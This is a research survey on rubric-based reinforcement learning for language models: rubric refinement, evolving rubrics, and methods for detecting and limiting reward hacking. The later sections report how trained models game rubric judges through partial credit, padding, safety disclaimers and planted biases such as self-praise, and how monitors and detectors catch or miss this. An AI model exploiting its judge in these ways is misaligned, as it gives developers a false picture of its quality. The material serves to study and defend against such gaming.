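With β = 0.1, a correct reward raises the average quality from 0.50 to 0.90. A reward that reverses the order of the worst half of the answers still gives 0.90, but one that reverses the best half gives only 0.60. As β approaches zero, this lower average falls to 0.50, the same as before training. The formula assumes that training only changes how often the model gives answers it could already write, but real training may also produce new ones.

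Zhang and colleagues therefore refine each rubric on strong answers before training begins:

1. GPT-4.1 writes an initial rubric from the question.
2. A judge scores a pool of answers by strong models with the current rubric.
3. GPT-4.1 looks for differences between the two highest-scoring answers and adds or rewrites criteria to reflect them. The process then returns to step 2.

In one example, two answers about a patient with serious symptoms had tied. The new criterion required an answer to say that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one did.

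The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B-Base on the resulting rubrics. The table gives the trained model's scores on two benchmarks and its win rates against the finished assistant, Qwen3-8B, all in percent. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was the weaker source of answers and Gemini 2.5 Pro the stronger one.

| Answers used to refine the rubric | General wins | Medical wins | HealthBench | Finance wins | PRBench finance |
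|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 21.7 | 30.0 | 37.2 | 26.9 |
| One pair, weaker model | 33.5 | 22.4 | 29.1 | 39.1 | 26.9 |
| One pair, stronger model | 36.8 | 26.5 | 31.6 | 42.2 | 28.4 |
| Four pairs, stronger model | 38.7 | 31.4 | 33.5 | 48.9 | 29.6 |
| Four pairs, several strong models | 39.7 | 34.4 | 35.1 | 49.6 | 30.2 |

Stronger and more varied answers led to better rubrics, although the trained model never won more than half of its comparisons. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons. The researchers used one model for both to rule out differences in preference between rubric writer and judge, but this makes the win rates weak evidence of what people would prefer. The benchmark gains are more convincing because experts wrote the benchmarks' criteria.

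The rubrics' agreement with GPT-4.1's preferences also rose, from 40.3% to 47.9% on pairs of strong answers and from 66.2% to 69.8% on pairs of weak ones. Ties counted as errors, so the figures for strong answers are low partly because the rubrics often gave both answers the same score. Rubrics refined on four pairs from a single strong model agreed slightly more often on strong answers, at 49.2%, but did slightly worse in training, so accuracy on strong answers does not fully explain training performance.

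In longer training runs, models trained with the initial rubrics peaked early and then got worse. The refined rubrics delayed this decline but did not prevent it.

### What any fixed list can miss

A refined rubric is still a finite list. Gupta, Shandilya and colleagues (2024), in *CARMO*, state a theorem about such lists. Let c₁ to cₙ be any criteria that assign numbers to pairs of questions and answers. Then there is some true measure of quality R for which

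smallest possible average of (R − a₁c₁ − … − aₙcₙ − b)² = variance of R

The right-hand side is the error from giving every answer the average score without reading it. For this R, no choice of weights a and constant b gives the rubric a lower error.

The proof constructs an R that is uncorrelated with every criterion, which is possible if replies can vary in more ways than the criteria measure. Suppose a user wants one recommendation for how to get from an airport to the city, and the criteria are "recommends the train" and "recommends the bus". A good reply meets exactly one of them. If all four combinations are equally common, neither criterion is correlated with quality, and the best weighted sum gives every reply the same score.

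A developer could fix this rubric by adding the criterion "recommends exactly one option". The theorem guarantees that the longer list still misses some other R, but that R may not matter to anyone. Gupta and colleagues say that their theorems offer insight into how fixed criteria fail and do not refute the criteria's performance in real settings. Chen and colleagues cite the work as showing that fixed rubrics "struggle to approximate complex reward functions", but the theorem proves only that a bad case exists.

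The theorem also does not show that rubrics are better than reward models, because a reward model's single score is a list with one entry. It even applies to the remedy in *CARMO* of writing new criteria for each question. If a generator always writes n criteria, their scores are still n functions of the question and the answer.

*Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) proves a bound on the error in each training update that is more useful in practice. If true quality is a weighted sum of the criteria in the rubric and some missing ones, the error is at most a constant times the total weight of the missing criteria. Leaving out minor criteria therefore does little harm, and adding an important one can help a lot. But the proof assumes that every criterion in the rubric belongs there, so it doesn't cover the damage from adding a bad one.

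### New criteria from pairs of answers

Their method, OnlineRubrics, starts with a rubric written by people and extends it at every training step:

1. The current model writes eight answers to a question. A comparison model, either the original model or the version from the previous step, writes eight more.
2. OpenAI's o3-mini compares the answers in pairs and turns differences that the rubric doesn't cover into weighted criteria.
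3. The model merges duplicates, which leaves about eight new criteria.
4. GPT-4.1-mini grades the current model's answers on the old and new criteria, and GRPO updates the model.

In the paper's example, a user asks how to test for carbon dioxide, and the rubric gives 9 points for saying that limewater turns milky. Two answers say this and get full marks, but one adds that the reaction is specific to carbon dioxide, and the other adds an irrelevant detail about solubility. Comparing the two answers can turn either difference into a criterion.

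Rezaei and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct separately on general and expert questions. The first two columns of the table give scores on human-written rubrics for other questions. The last two give win rates on AlpacaEval after training on the general questions. The final row uses the previous step's model for comparison.

| Training rubric | General | Expert | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval, corrected for length |
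|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 55.4 | 33.6 | 30.0 | 28.2 |
| Human-written, fixed | 61.0 | 39.2 | 46.4 | 28.0 |
| With criteria from single answers | 62.9 | 40.9 | 48.1 | 29.4 |
| With criteria from pairs | 63.2 | 41.5 | 55.0 | 30.4 |

New criteria improved on a fixed rubric by a little over two points on both sets of questions. The largest gain, 8.6 points on AlpacaEval, shrinks to 2.4 after the correction for length, so longer answers probably account for much of it. Criteria based on single answers produced most of the gain on the human-written rubrics, and comparing pairs of answers added less than a point.

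A changing rubric makes training harder to monitor. A reward of 0.7 may be based on different criteria this week than last week, so the reward no longer measures progress. The researchers therefore tested the model on fixed rubrics.

### Adding and dropping criteria in DR Tulu

OnlineRubrics only adds criteria to the rubric it starts with. In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) also drop criteria that no longer distinguish between the answers. They used their method to train an 8-billion-parameter model that searches the web and scientific papers and writes long reports with citations.

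Before training, GPT-4.1 reads search results for each question and writes criteria that stay in the rubric throughout. At every training step, it reads the reports and search records of the model being trained and adds positive criteria, which reward strengths or useful facts the model has found, and negative criteria, which penalize shared faults, such as copying source text word for word to make citations look accurate. GPT-4.1-mini gives each report 0, 0.5 or 1 on each criterion. A program removes added criteria on which all reports score the same and keeps those whose scores have the highest standard deviation, up to a fixed number.

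This keeps the rubric short and informative, but a criterion's standard deviation doesn't measure its importance. With yes-or-no scores, a criterion that four of eight reports meet has a standard deviation of 0.5, while one that only one report fails has 0.33. The program may therefore drop a criterion that catches a rare but serious fault and keep one that detects a trivial difference. Dropping a criterion that every report meets also removes the reward for continuing to meet it.

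The model trained with the evolving criteria averaged up to 2 points higher across three benchmarks than one trained on the initial search-based criteria alone, and the gap widened during training. This was a small part of the total gain from reinforcement learning, which raised the average on four benchmarks from 53.9 to 65.6 over the full run.

Basing the initial criteria on search results also helped, giving an average of 56.7 in a separate test with fixed rubrics, compared with 55.6 for criteria that a model wrote from its own knowledge. Shao and colleagues also replaced both GPT models with Qwen3-8B, DR Tulu's starting model. After 1,000 steps the average was 58.3, only 1.3 points lower than with the GPT models, so the method doesn't depend on a stronger model to write or apply the rubric.

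### One model for rubrics and answers

Li, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *EvoLM*, go further and have the model in training write its own rubrics. The same Qwen3-8B model writes answers under one prompt and rubrics under another, while a much smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B, acts as the judge and never changes. Training alternates between two phases of 50 steps:

- The model learns to write answers that score well on its current rubrics.
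- The model learns to write rubrics that help the judge tell a better answer from a worse one.

The second phase needs to know which answer is better, and no person says so. Li and colleagues mainly assume that a current answer is better than one the model wrote 20 to 100 steps earlier. The reward for a rubric is

0.7 × (score of the better answer − score of the worse one) + 0.3 × (1 if the format is valid, otherwise 0)

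If the judge gives the newer answer 0.8 and the older one 0.5, a valid rubric earns 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.51.

The trained model averaged 69.3% on 12 benchmarks, compared with 68.3% when the researchers trained the rubric writer first and then froze it, and 66.7% with rubrics from GPT-4.1. The whole one-point lead over the frozen rubric writer comes from AlpacaEval and the coding test HumanEval+. On the other ten benchmarks, the model averaged slightly lower than it did with the frozen writer. HumanEval+ also accounts for about 90% of the lead over GPT-4.1's rubrics. On AlpacaEval, the only one of the 12 that tests open-ended answers, the model scored higher with GPT-4.1's rubrics (45.5% versus 42.2%).

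Training made the criteria more concrete. The share that named a specific expected value rose from 6.9% to 19.3%. In the rubric for one maths problem, a criterion requiring the maximum area to be 144 carried 80% of the weight. A small judge can check that easily, but the rubric is reliable only if its writer solved the problem correctly. Because the same model also writes the answers, it may make the same mistake in both the rubric and the answer, and the wrong answer would then be rewarded.

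### Adding one criterion at a time

In Rubric Curriculum RL, people write all the criteria in advance, and training adds one every 100 steps. The newest criterion gets half of the weight, and the earlier ones share the rest equally. With four criteria in use, the newest has a weight of 1/2 and each of the others has 1/6.

Motwani and colleagues chose the interval after training models on one criterion at a time. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked after about 100 steps and then declined.

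The judge is a frozen copy of the original model. For each criterion, it compares each story with every other story in the group, and the story's reward is the share of comparisons it wins. This prevents ties at full marks, because the judge must pick a winner even between two excellent stories. But the number of comparisons grows quickly. Eight stories make 28 pairs, so 13 criteria require 364 comparisons per prompt.

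The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with and without each part of the method. The table gives each version's win rate against the original model in fiction and its reported improvement over that model on HealthBench.

| Test and type of reward | All criteria from the start | Criteria added gradually |
|---|---|---|
| Fiction, separate scores | 57.5% | 55.7% |
| Fiction, comparisons | 69.6% | 73.9% |
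| HealthBench, separate scores | +8.3% | +13.4% |
| HealthBench, comparisons | Not reported | +14.6% |

In fiction, most of the gain came from comparing stories, and gradual criteria helped only when combined with comparison. On health questions, the gradual criteria made the larger difference. Motwani and colleagues suggest that health criteria are easier to check, so a judge can score them reliably without a comparison. The order of the criteria seems to matter little, since three random orders gave win rates of 73.9% to 81.0% in fiction.

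### Whether the standard drifts

A model that helps write its own rubric may drift away from what people want. OnlineRubrics, DR Tulu and EvoLM all favour criteria that distinguish between answers, but a criterion can do that by measuring length or tone instead of accuracy. The risk is greatest in EvoLM, which assumes that newer answers are better. If training temporarily makes answers worse, a rubric still earns a higher reward for scoring the newer ones above the older ones.

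The limewater example shows how easily a bad criterion can get into a rubric. Both carbon dioxide and sulfur dioxide turn limewater milky, but Rezaei and colleagues present the claim that only carbon dioxide does this as a desirable addition that the original rubric fails to reward. A criterion that rewarded this claim would teach the model to state a falsehood with confidence.

Each method has some protection against drift, but the evidence for it varies.

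| Method | Safeguard | Relevant evidence |
|---|---|---|
| OnlineRubrics | Human-written criteria stay in the rubric | Scores on separate human-written rubrics rose, but the main comparison has no version without this safeguard |
| DR Tulu | The initial criteria stay, and negative ones target new tricks | Scores rose on benchmarks with rubrics that people wrote or checked, but the main tests don't isolate either safeguard |
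| EvoLM | The judge stays fixed, and a penalty limits changes to the rubric writer | Its rubrics agreed with expert ones on 58.4% of pairs of health answers and 59.3% of pairs of research answers |
| Rubric Curriculum RL | People write every criterion, and the judge stays fixed | Annotators preferred the trained model's stories to the original model's in 70.5% of comparisons |

EvoLM's agreement with experts is low, since guessing would give 50%. GPT-4.1's rubrics did worse, at 52.5% and 51.0%, but the same small judge applied all the rubrics, so its mistakes may explain part of the low agreement. When Li and colleagues removed the reward for valid formatting, the share of valid rubrics fell from over 85% to 23%. The formatting reward keeps rubrics readable but doesn't stop them from rewarding the wrong things.

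*EvoRubric* (2026) describes another method in which one model writes both answers and criteria. The method keeps a fixed base rubric separate and allows at most ten added criteria per question. Ten added criteria could still outweigh a short base rubric unless the developer also limits their total weight.

In Rubric Curriculum RL, three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories. Their judgements are the most direct evidence that training on a changing rubric can produce stories people like. But the annotators compared the trained model with the original one, so their judgements don't show whether a fixed rubric would have done as well. Testing that would require a blind comparison between two models that differ only in whether their rubric changed during training.

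## How trained models game a rubric, and how to detect it

A model can learn to raise its rubric score without writing better answers. Researchers call this reward hacking. It doesn't require intent, because training makes high-scoring answers more likely regardless of why they scored well.

Suppose a reply about ibuprofen says that "long-term use can have side effects", and the judge misapplies the rubric by counting this as the required kidney warning. Another reply meets every criterion but recommends a dangerous dose of acetaminophen. The judge correctly gives it full marks because the rubric has no criterion about doses. A better judge would solve the first problem but not the second.

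Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured the two problems separately in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They work at Scale AI, which also published *Rubrics as Rewards*, so the company is reporting a weakness in a method it helped popularize.

### One policy and two training judges

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions or 19,800 science questions, with rubrics from RubricHub. For each subject, they trained the model once with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, keeping all other settings the same.

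Three frontier models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) acted as reference judges. They graded answers with the same rubrics, but their scores were not used in training. The table compares the training judges' verdicts with the reference judges' majority verdict on answers from the model before training. Figures are percentages of all verdicts.

| Training judge | Subject | Agreement | False positives | False negatives |
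|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1 | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 82.9 | 10.3 | 6.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 75.8 | 19.8 | 4.4 |

During training, the model answered the same 300 test questions every 25 steps. Mahmoud and colleagues looked at the criteria that the training judge had started to credit since the previous check, and calculated

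exploitation rate = weight of new credits that all three reference judges reject / weight of all new credits

If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight, and all three reference judges reject four of them, the rate is 40%.

| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

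By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, about two in three new credits were undeserved. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the effect is not limited to the smallest model.

The rate can also rise because real improvement runs out. If undeserved credits stay at 40 per check while deserved ones fall from 60 to 20, the rate goes from 40% to 67% even though the model has learned no new ways to game the rubric. HealthBench gives better evidence of harm, because physicians wrote its rubrics and a different judge, GPT-4.1, applied them. The score of the model trained with the weak judge rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7%, losing about a fifth of its gain. With the strong training judge, the score reached 31.9% and ended at 31.6%.

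The rates for the strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, are harder to interpret because it was about as accurate as the reference judges that checked it. When the researchers compared all the judges with human experts on a separate set of answers, GPT-OSS-120B had a macro F1 of about 80 out of 100 in both subjects, and the reference judges scored between 79 and 81. Some of the credits the reference judges rejected were therefore probably deserved, even though requiring all three to agree makes the measure cautious. GPT-4o-mini was clearly worse, at 76.3 in medicine and 74.5 in science.

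### Three kinds of undeserved credit

The four runs produced 53,447 undeserved credits. For each one, GPT-5.4 wrote a one-sentence description of why the judge had made the mistake, and a smaller model sorted these descriptions into three types. The examples in the table are invented.

| Type of mistake | Share | Criterion | What the reply contains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge accepts part of a requirement | 36.0% | Names the kidney risk and explains who is most at risk | The kidney risk, but not who is most at risk |
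| The judge treats implied content as stated | 34.6% | States that ibuprofen can weaken lisinopril | Advice to check blood pressure more often |
| The judge accepts something related | 29.4% | States that the two drugs together can harm the kidneys | A warning that ibuprofen can irritate the stomach |

The actual cases were similar. One judge accepted several examples when the criterion required at least three, each with an explanation. Another accepted the required recommendation even though the reason for it was missing.

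GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the mix of mistakes was nearly the same. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes reflect fundamental limits of checking answers against rubrics. The wording of the criteria may also contribute. A rubric that followed PRBench's rule of one requirement per criterion would give the judge few chances to accept an answer that meets only part of a criterion.

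Telling the judge to be strict is evidently not enough, since the grading prompt already included an instruction to fail a criterion if any part of it was missing. Grading each criterion in a separate call changed the judge's agreement with medical experts by less than 1.5 points, a smaller effect than *RubricEval* found.

### Higher rubric scores for worse answers

To study the second problem, the researchers took the final medical model from the run with the strong judge and compared its answers with the original model's on 500 questions. When the three reference judges used the rubrics, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions. When they judged without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. (A table in the paper that leaves out ties gives 86.3% and 82.2%.)

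The judges without a rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities:

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. The longer answers covered more of what the rubric listed, but the judges rated them worse in every other respect.

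Some of these judges' own biases came from their instructions. They were instructed to score a long list with several errors lower than a short, accurate answer, and their correctness scale ran from 7 for no errors to 1 for five or more. A long answer therefore scores lower than a short one even if the same share of its claims is false. This seems to be roughly what happened. As the model met more of the criteria that reward added content, its answers tended to contain more claims and more false ones, but the share of false claims had no clear relationship to the number of those criteria met.

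An extra false claim can still harm a patient, so counting errors is reasonable. But how much worse the trained model is overall depends on how much readers value brevity, and no people took part in this comparison.

Mahmoud and colleagues trace the problem to the balance of the rubrics. A presence criterion rewards an answer for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. An absence criterion rewards it for avoiding an error or other fault. It is easy to list what a good answer should include, but nobody can list every way in which an answer could mislead. A language model sorted 12,956 criteria from the medical rubrics, with this result:

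| Type of criterion | Share of weight | Met before training | Met after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specific statements | 49.4% | 21.1% | 33.7% |
| Lists of required items | 17.9% | 28.0% | 46.1% |
| Style and formatting | 11.3% | 54.2% | 59.9% |
| Safety disclaimers | 8.4% | 25.6% | 60.4% |
| Mentions of a topic | 3.3% | 35.0% | 58.4% |
| **All presence criteria** | **90.2%** | **27.6%** | **42.5%** |
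| **All absence criteria** | **8.6%** | **51.6%** | **49.6%** |

The largest gain was in safety disclaimers, which a model can add to almost any medical answer without knowing much about the question.

The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is correlational. The researchers did not train a model on rubrics with a different balance, and they ran each setup only once, so another run could have turned out differently. They also tested the trained model on HealthBench, where absence criteria have 22.5% of the weight. Its overall rating there was 0.24 points below the original model's, compared with 1.02 points below on the medical test questions. But HealthBench also has different questions, and the model had still trained on the unbalanced rubrics.

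### Experiments with a planted bias

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which of a judge's biases a model is exploiting or when it started. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore added a known bias to the judge. Their reward was

ordinary rubric score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the planted feature, otherwise 0)

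During training, the model received only the total, while the researchers recorded both parts. In each run, they planted one of four features: particular words, phrases of good wishes, praise for the answer itself, or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets, one of instructions and one of health questions, and reward hacking appeared in six of the eight runs.

Wang and colleagues dated its start to the first step at which the average bonus had reached about 0.1, meaning roughly a fifth of answers had the feature, and the feature was also common among the highest-scoring answers. They tried 12 combinations of thresholds and used the step that came up most often. The table gives this step and the trained model's score on IFBench for instructions or HealthBench for health questions. Before training, the model scored 31.7 on IFBench and 42.8 on HealthBench.

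| Training set | Planted preference | Start of hacking | Benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions | None | – | 33.3 |
| Instructions | Particular words | Step 116 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Fixed format | Step 301 | 27.3 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | Step 478 | 23.7 |
| Health | None | – | 47.4 |
| Health | Good wishes | Step 68 | 43.2 |
| Health | Particular words | Step 91 | 44.4 |
| Health | Self-praise | Step 460 | 36.1 |

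Every model that exploited a planted bias scored lower on its benchmark than the model trained without that bias, and four of the six scored lower than they had before training. Self-praise took the longest to appear and lowered benchmark scores the most in both sets.

The researchers think a model finds a bias sooner if good answers already tend to have the feature it favors. They measured this tendency over the first 60 steps with an odds ratio, the odds that a good answer has the feature divided by the odds for other answers. The ratio was about 1 for good wishes and particular words, but only 0.53 and 0.57 for self-praise, so training on the task itself worked against self-praise at first. With only six runs, the pattern is tentative, but it suggests the first tricks a model learns may look like ordinary features of good answers.

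Once a bias was established, most models exploited it quickly. The fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was hard for the model to produce. Even when asked for it directly, Qwen3-4B produced it only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other features.

A known starting point also lets researchers test detectors. Wang and colleagues built an agent that reads the questions, rubrics, answers and total scores in the training log but isn't told what bonus they planted. The agent compares answers from early and late in training, proposes a trick that could explain the difference, counts how often the trick occurs, and then narrows down when it began.

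| Detector | Average error in steps | Runs missed |
|---|---|---|
| Specialized agent with Qwen3.5-plus | 20 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Qwen3.5-plus | 33 | 0 of 6 |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus | 46 | 0 of 6 |
| Fixed monitor that reads the model's reasoning | 72 in the runs it detected | 3 of 6 |

The fixed monitor examined one step at a time, so it could not detect that a harmless phrase had become universal. Most of the specialized agent's error came from the format run, where the change was gradual. The comparison includes only runs with hacking, so it doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm. A bonus of 0.5 for one visible feature is also a much cleaner target than the mixture of small biases in a real judge.

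### Stronger judges and more absence criteria

Using a stronger judge during training is the remedy with the most direct evidence, because Mahmoud and colleagues changed only the judge between the two runs in each subject. In medicine, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 to 0.95 points on the seven-point scale, as graded by GPT-5.4 without a rubric. In science, the drop shrank from 1.65 to 0.31 points.

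The strong judge costs substantially more to run, but a smaller one might be good enough. GPT-OSS-20B agreed with the reference judges on more than 90% of verdicts in both subjects, although the researchers did not train a policy with it. Size alone doesn't predict agreement, since the larger Qwen3-30B-A3B agreed on only 62% of medical verdicts because it passed far too many criteria.

There is little evidence that adding absence criteria fixes an unbalanced rubric. Mahmoud et al. proposed it as a next step but did not test it. He et al. added criteria against self-evaluation and similar tricks when they trained on instructions, but Gunjal et al. found that removing the pitfall criteria from their rubrics made no difference.

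A few absence criteria may not be enough to discourage a model from adding extra paragraphs. Suppose an extra paragraph has a 50% chance of meeting a presence criterion worth 5 points, and a 20% chance of introducing a false claim that loses 5 points. On average, the paragraph gains 2.5 points and loses 1, so training favours adding it. The penalty would have to exceed 12.5 points before adding the paragraph lowered the average score.

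A yes-or-no criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" also penalizes an answer only once, however many false claims it contains. Deducting points for each false claim would avoid this, if the judge can recognize false claims reliably. A length penalty, like the one in HealthBench Professional, is easier to apply and reduces the points a model can gain by padding, but it also discourages useful long answers.

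### Dropping criteria at random

At each training step, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out a random share of the rubric's criteria, always keeping at least three, and calculates the reward from the rest.

The score of the ibuprofen reply that left out the kidneys and the other painkiller would depend on which criteria the reward included at each step. If one step included only the kidney criterion, the referral and the advice about lisinopril, the reply would score (0.7 + 0.9) / 2.6 = 0.62. If another included only the weakened effect of lisinopril, the kidneys and the other painkiller, it would score 1.0 / 2.3 = 0.43. The same criteria apply to all answers in a GRPO group, because otherwise their scores would not be comparable.

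The idea is that a trick which satisfies one criterion no longer earns a reward at every step. Let d_k be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion k and the group's average verdict, w_k the criterion's weight, and f the share of criteria dropped. If each criterion drops out independently, the answer's lead over the group, before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, has

mean = (1 − f) · Σ w_k d_k

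variance = f(1 − f) · Σ (w_k d_k)²

Dropout makes the reward noisier for answers that depend on one criterion. Suppose two answers both lead their group by 0.5, one because of a single criterion and the other by 0.1 on each of five. With half of the criteria dropped, both lead by 0.25 on average, but the standard deviation is 0.25 for the first and 0.11 for the second. Yang and colleagues present this argument as an intuition and have not shown that it explains their results.

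They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the models' answers to other questions from HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model. "Late" is the average score over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, late | Science, best | Science, late |
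|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropping half of the criteria raised the late scores by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 points in science, but dropping 60% made the late medical score slightly worse than dropping none. Dropout mainly limits the damage from training too long. It barely changed the best scores, and quality still fell a long way after the peak. In science, a model trained without dropout and stopped at its best checkpoint scored 67.5, while one trained with dropout past its peak scored 57.4.

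The gains in medicine may be due to chance. Yang and colleagues repeated only one of these settings, the 4-billion-parameter medical model with half of the criteria dropped. Its late score was 26.2 in the first run and 23.1 in the second, compared with 23.2 without dropout. The science result is more convincing because both dropout rates raised the late score at all three model sizes.

A rubric can contain several versions of the same requirement, as the RubricHub sample did. If each of two duplicates independently has a 50% chance of being dropped, both are dropped only 25% of the time. The researchers therefore tried grouping criteria with similar wording and dropping whole groups. This raised late scores by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8-point gain compares the later run of each method in the repeated setting, but in the earlier runs, grouping lowered the score by 1.1 points.

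### Attacking the rubric before training

Dropout cannot penalize a fault that no criterion covers. RubricArmor, a method that Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe in *Rubric Armor*, looks for such faults before training starts:

1. A model writes an answer that should meet every criterion but contains a serious defect.
2. One judge checks that the answer gets full marks, and another confirms that the defect is real and serious.
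3. A model revises the rubric. The revision replaces the old rubric only if the bad answer now loses points and a reviewing model finds the other valid criteria intact.

The process repeats up to seven times and ends early after three rounds without a revision. In one of the paper's examples, an answer to a question about the capital of France correctly names Paris but places it in Asia. The original rubric checked only the city's name, so the answer received full marks until the revision added a criterion for the location.

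On nine sets of answer pairs, rubrics written directly from the question picked the better answer 70.1% of the time, compared with 74.0% for rubrics from *Chasing the Tail*, the best competing method, and 77.1% for RubricArmor's. Having the attacking model write real answers with deliberate defects seems to matter, since accuracy was 71.7% when it only described possible defects and 72.8% when it wrote answers without trying to make them bad. The rubrics hardly grew in length, so the improvement came from better criteria.

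The gain depends on the model that writes the rubric. On JudgeBench, one of the three sources of answer pairs, RubricArmor raised the accuracy of rubrics written by Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, the model used in the main comparison, from 62.1% to 73.6%. The accuracy of rubrics written by GLM-5.1 rose only from 85.4% to 86.3%.

Yang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 questions. RubricArmor did best on 13 of 15 combinations of model and measure, sometimes by very little. With RubricArmor, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a length-corrected win rate of 33.6% on AlpacaEval, compared with 32.4% with the best competing method and 28.9% before training. The researchers see indirect evidence of less reward hacking because the lead remained after correcting for length and style. Tracking the rubric score and an independent measure of quality throughout training, as the other studies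 did, would give more direct evidence.

### When the model stops learning from the rubric

Early stopping works only if the developer can find the right moment. The training judge is no help, because its score usually keeps rising. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that requires no judge, which they call the self-internalization gap:

1. Put the rubric in the model's own prompt and have it write ten answers to each test question.
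2. Calculate the average log-probability that the model assigns to each token of these answers, once with the rubric in the prompt and once without it.
3. Subtract the first figure from the second and average over all the answers.

gap = average of (log-probability without the rubric − log-probability with it)

If the averages are −0.8 without the rubric and −0.5 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap moves towards zero as the model learns to write the same way without the rubric as it would with it. If the gap stops closing, this suggests that the model has stopped learning what the rubric describes, even if the training judge's score is still rising.

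The comparison makes sense because the model could already follow the rubrics when it saw them. The reference judges gave the original medical model 75% of the points with the rubric in its prompt and 25% without it. Training under the weak judge never raised the no-rubric score above 38%.

In all four main runs, the gap and the reference judges' score peaked within 100 steps of each other. The researchers also report correlations of 0.91 to 0.97 between the two, but curves that both rise for most of a run will often correlate strongly, so the timing of the peaks is better evidence. For medical policies of three sizes trained with the weak judge, stopping at the gap's peak gave a reference score at most 0.13 points out of 100 below its highest value. Stopping at the training judge's highest score gave one 0.45 to 1.81 points below. The benefit was small because the reference score fell only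 slightly after its peak.

The gap cannot reveal an incomplete rubric, because the rubric defines the target. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing until the end, but judges without a rubric preferred the original model. Calculating the gap also requires the model's token probabilities, which developers who train through a company's API may not have.

### Which curves to plot and when to stop

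A developer can combine these measurements into a routine. It starts with about 300 questions that the model never trains on. Every 20 to 25 steps, the model answers them, and the developer saves a copy of the model and plots these curves:

- the training judge's score with the full rubric
- a stronger judge's score for the same answers and rubric, ideally from a different model family
- the share of absence criteria met
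- the average length of the answers
- the share of comparisons that the current model wins against the original, when judges see both answers but no rubric

Checking with a stronger judge costs little compared with training. The medical runs had five passes over 12,519 questions with 16 answers each, or about a million calls to the training judge. Grading 300 answers every 25 steps with one reference judge would have added about 5,700 calls. Even at 20 times the price per call, these would have cost about 11% as much as the training judge. If the stronger judge is still too expensive to use this often, the self-internalization gap can be used instead.

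A gap between the two judges' scores is a warning sign of hacking if it widens while the training judge's score rises. A gap alone is not, since the training judge may always have been more generous. As long as a judge's error rates stay the same, real improvement narrows the gap. For example, the earlier judge passes 97.5% of met criteria and 50% of failed ones. If the true share of criteria met rises from 0.4 to 0.6, this judge's average score rises from 0.69 to 0.785, and the gap between its score and the true share shrinks from 0.29 to 0.185. If the gap between the two judges widens, the model's answers have changed in a way that misleads the training judge more often, or the reference judge's errors have changed.

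The medical run without dropout in *Rubric Dropout* shows the typical pattern. Claude Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

| What the curves do | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges' scores and the win rate rise | Real improvement | Continue |
| The training judge's score rises, the stronger judge's levels off or falls | The model is exploiting the judge's mistakes | Stop, go back to the stronger judge's best checkpoint, and replace the judge or clarify the criteria |
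| Both judges' scores rise, the win rate falls, and answers get longer | The rubric leaves out important faults | Stop, go back to the best win rate, and revise the rubric before training again |
| All the curves level off | The model has little left to learn from this rubric | Stop, or make the rubric more demanding |

One bad checkpoint is not enough reason to stop training. If scores for individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.2, the average over 300 questions has a standard error of about 0.012, so a drop of one point out of 100 may be noise. A reasonable rule is to stop when the stronger judge's score has not exceeded its best value for 100 steps, or when the win rate has fallen at several checks in a row. In the medical run from *Rubric Dropout*, this rule would have ended training around step 340 instead of 600. The developer should then test the chosen checkpoint on new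 questions, because the best of many noisy scores is usually a little too high.

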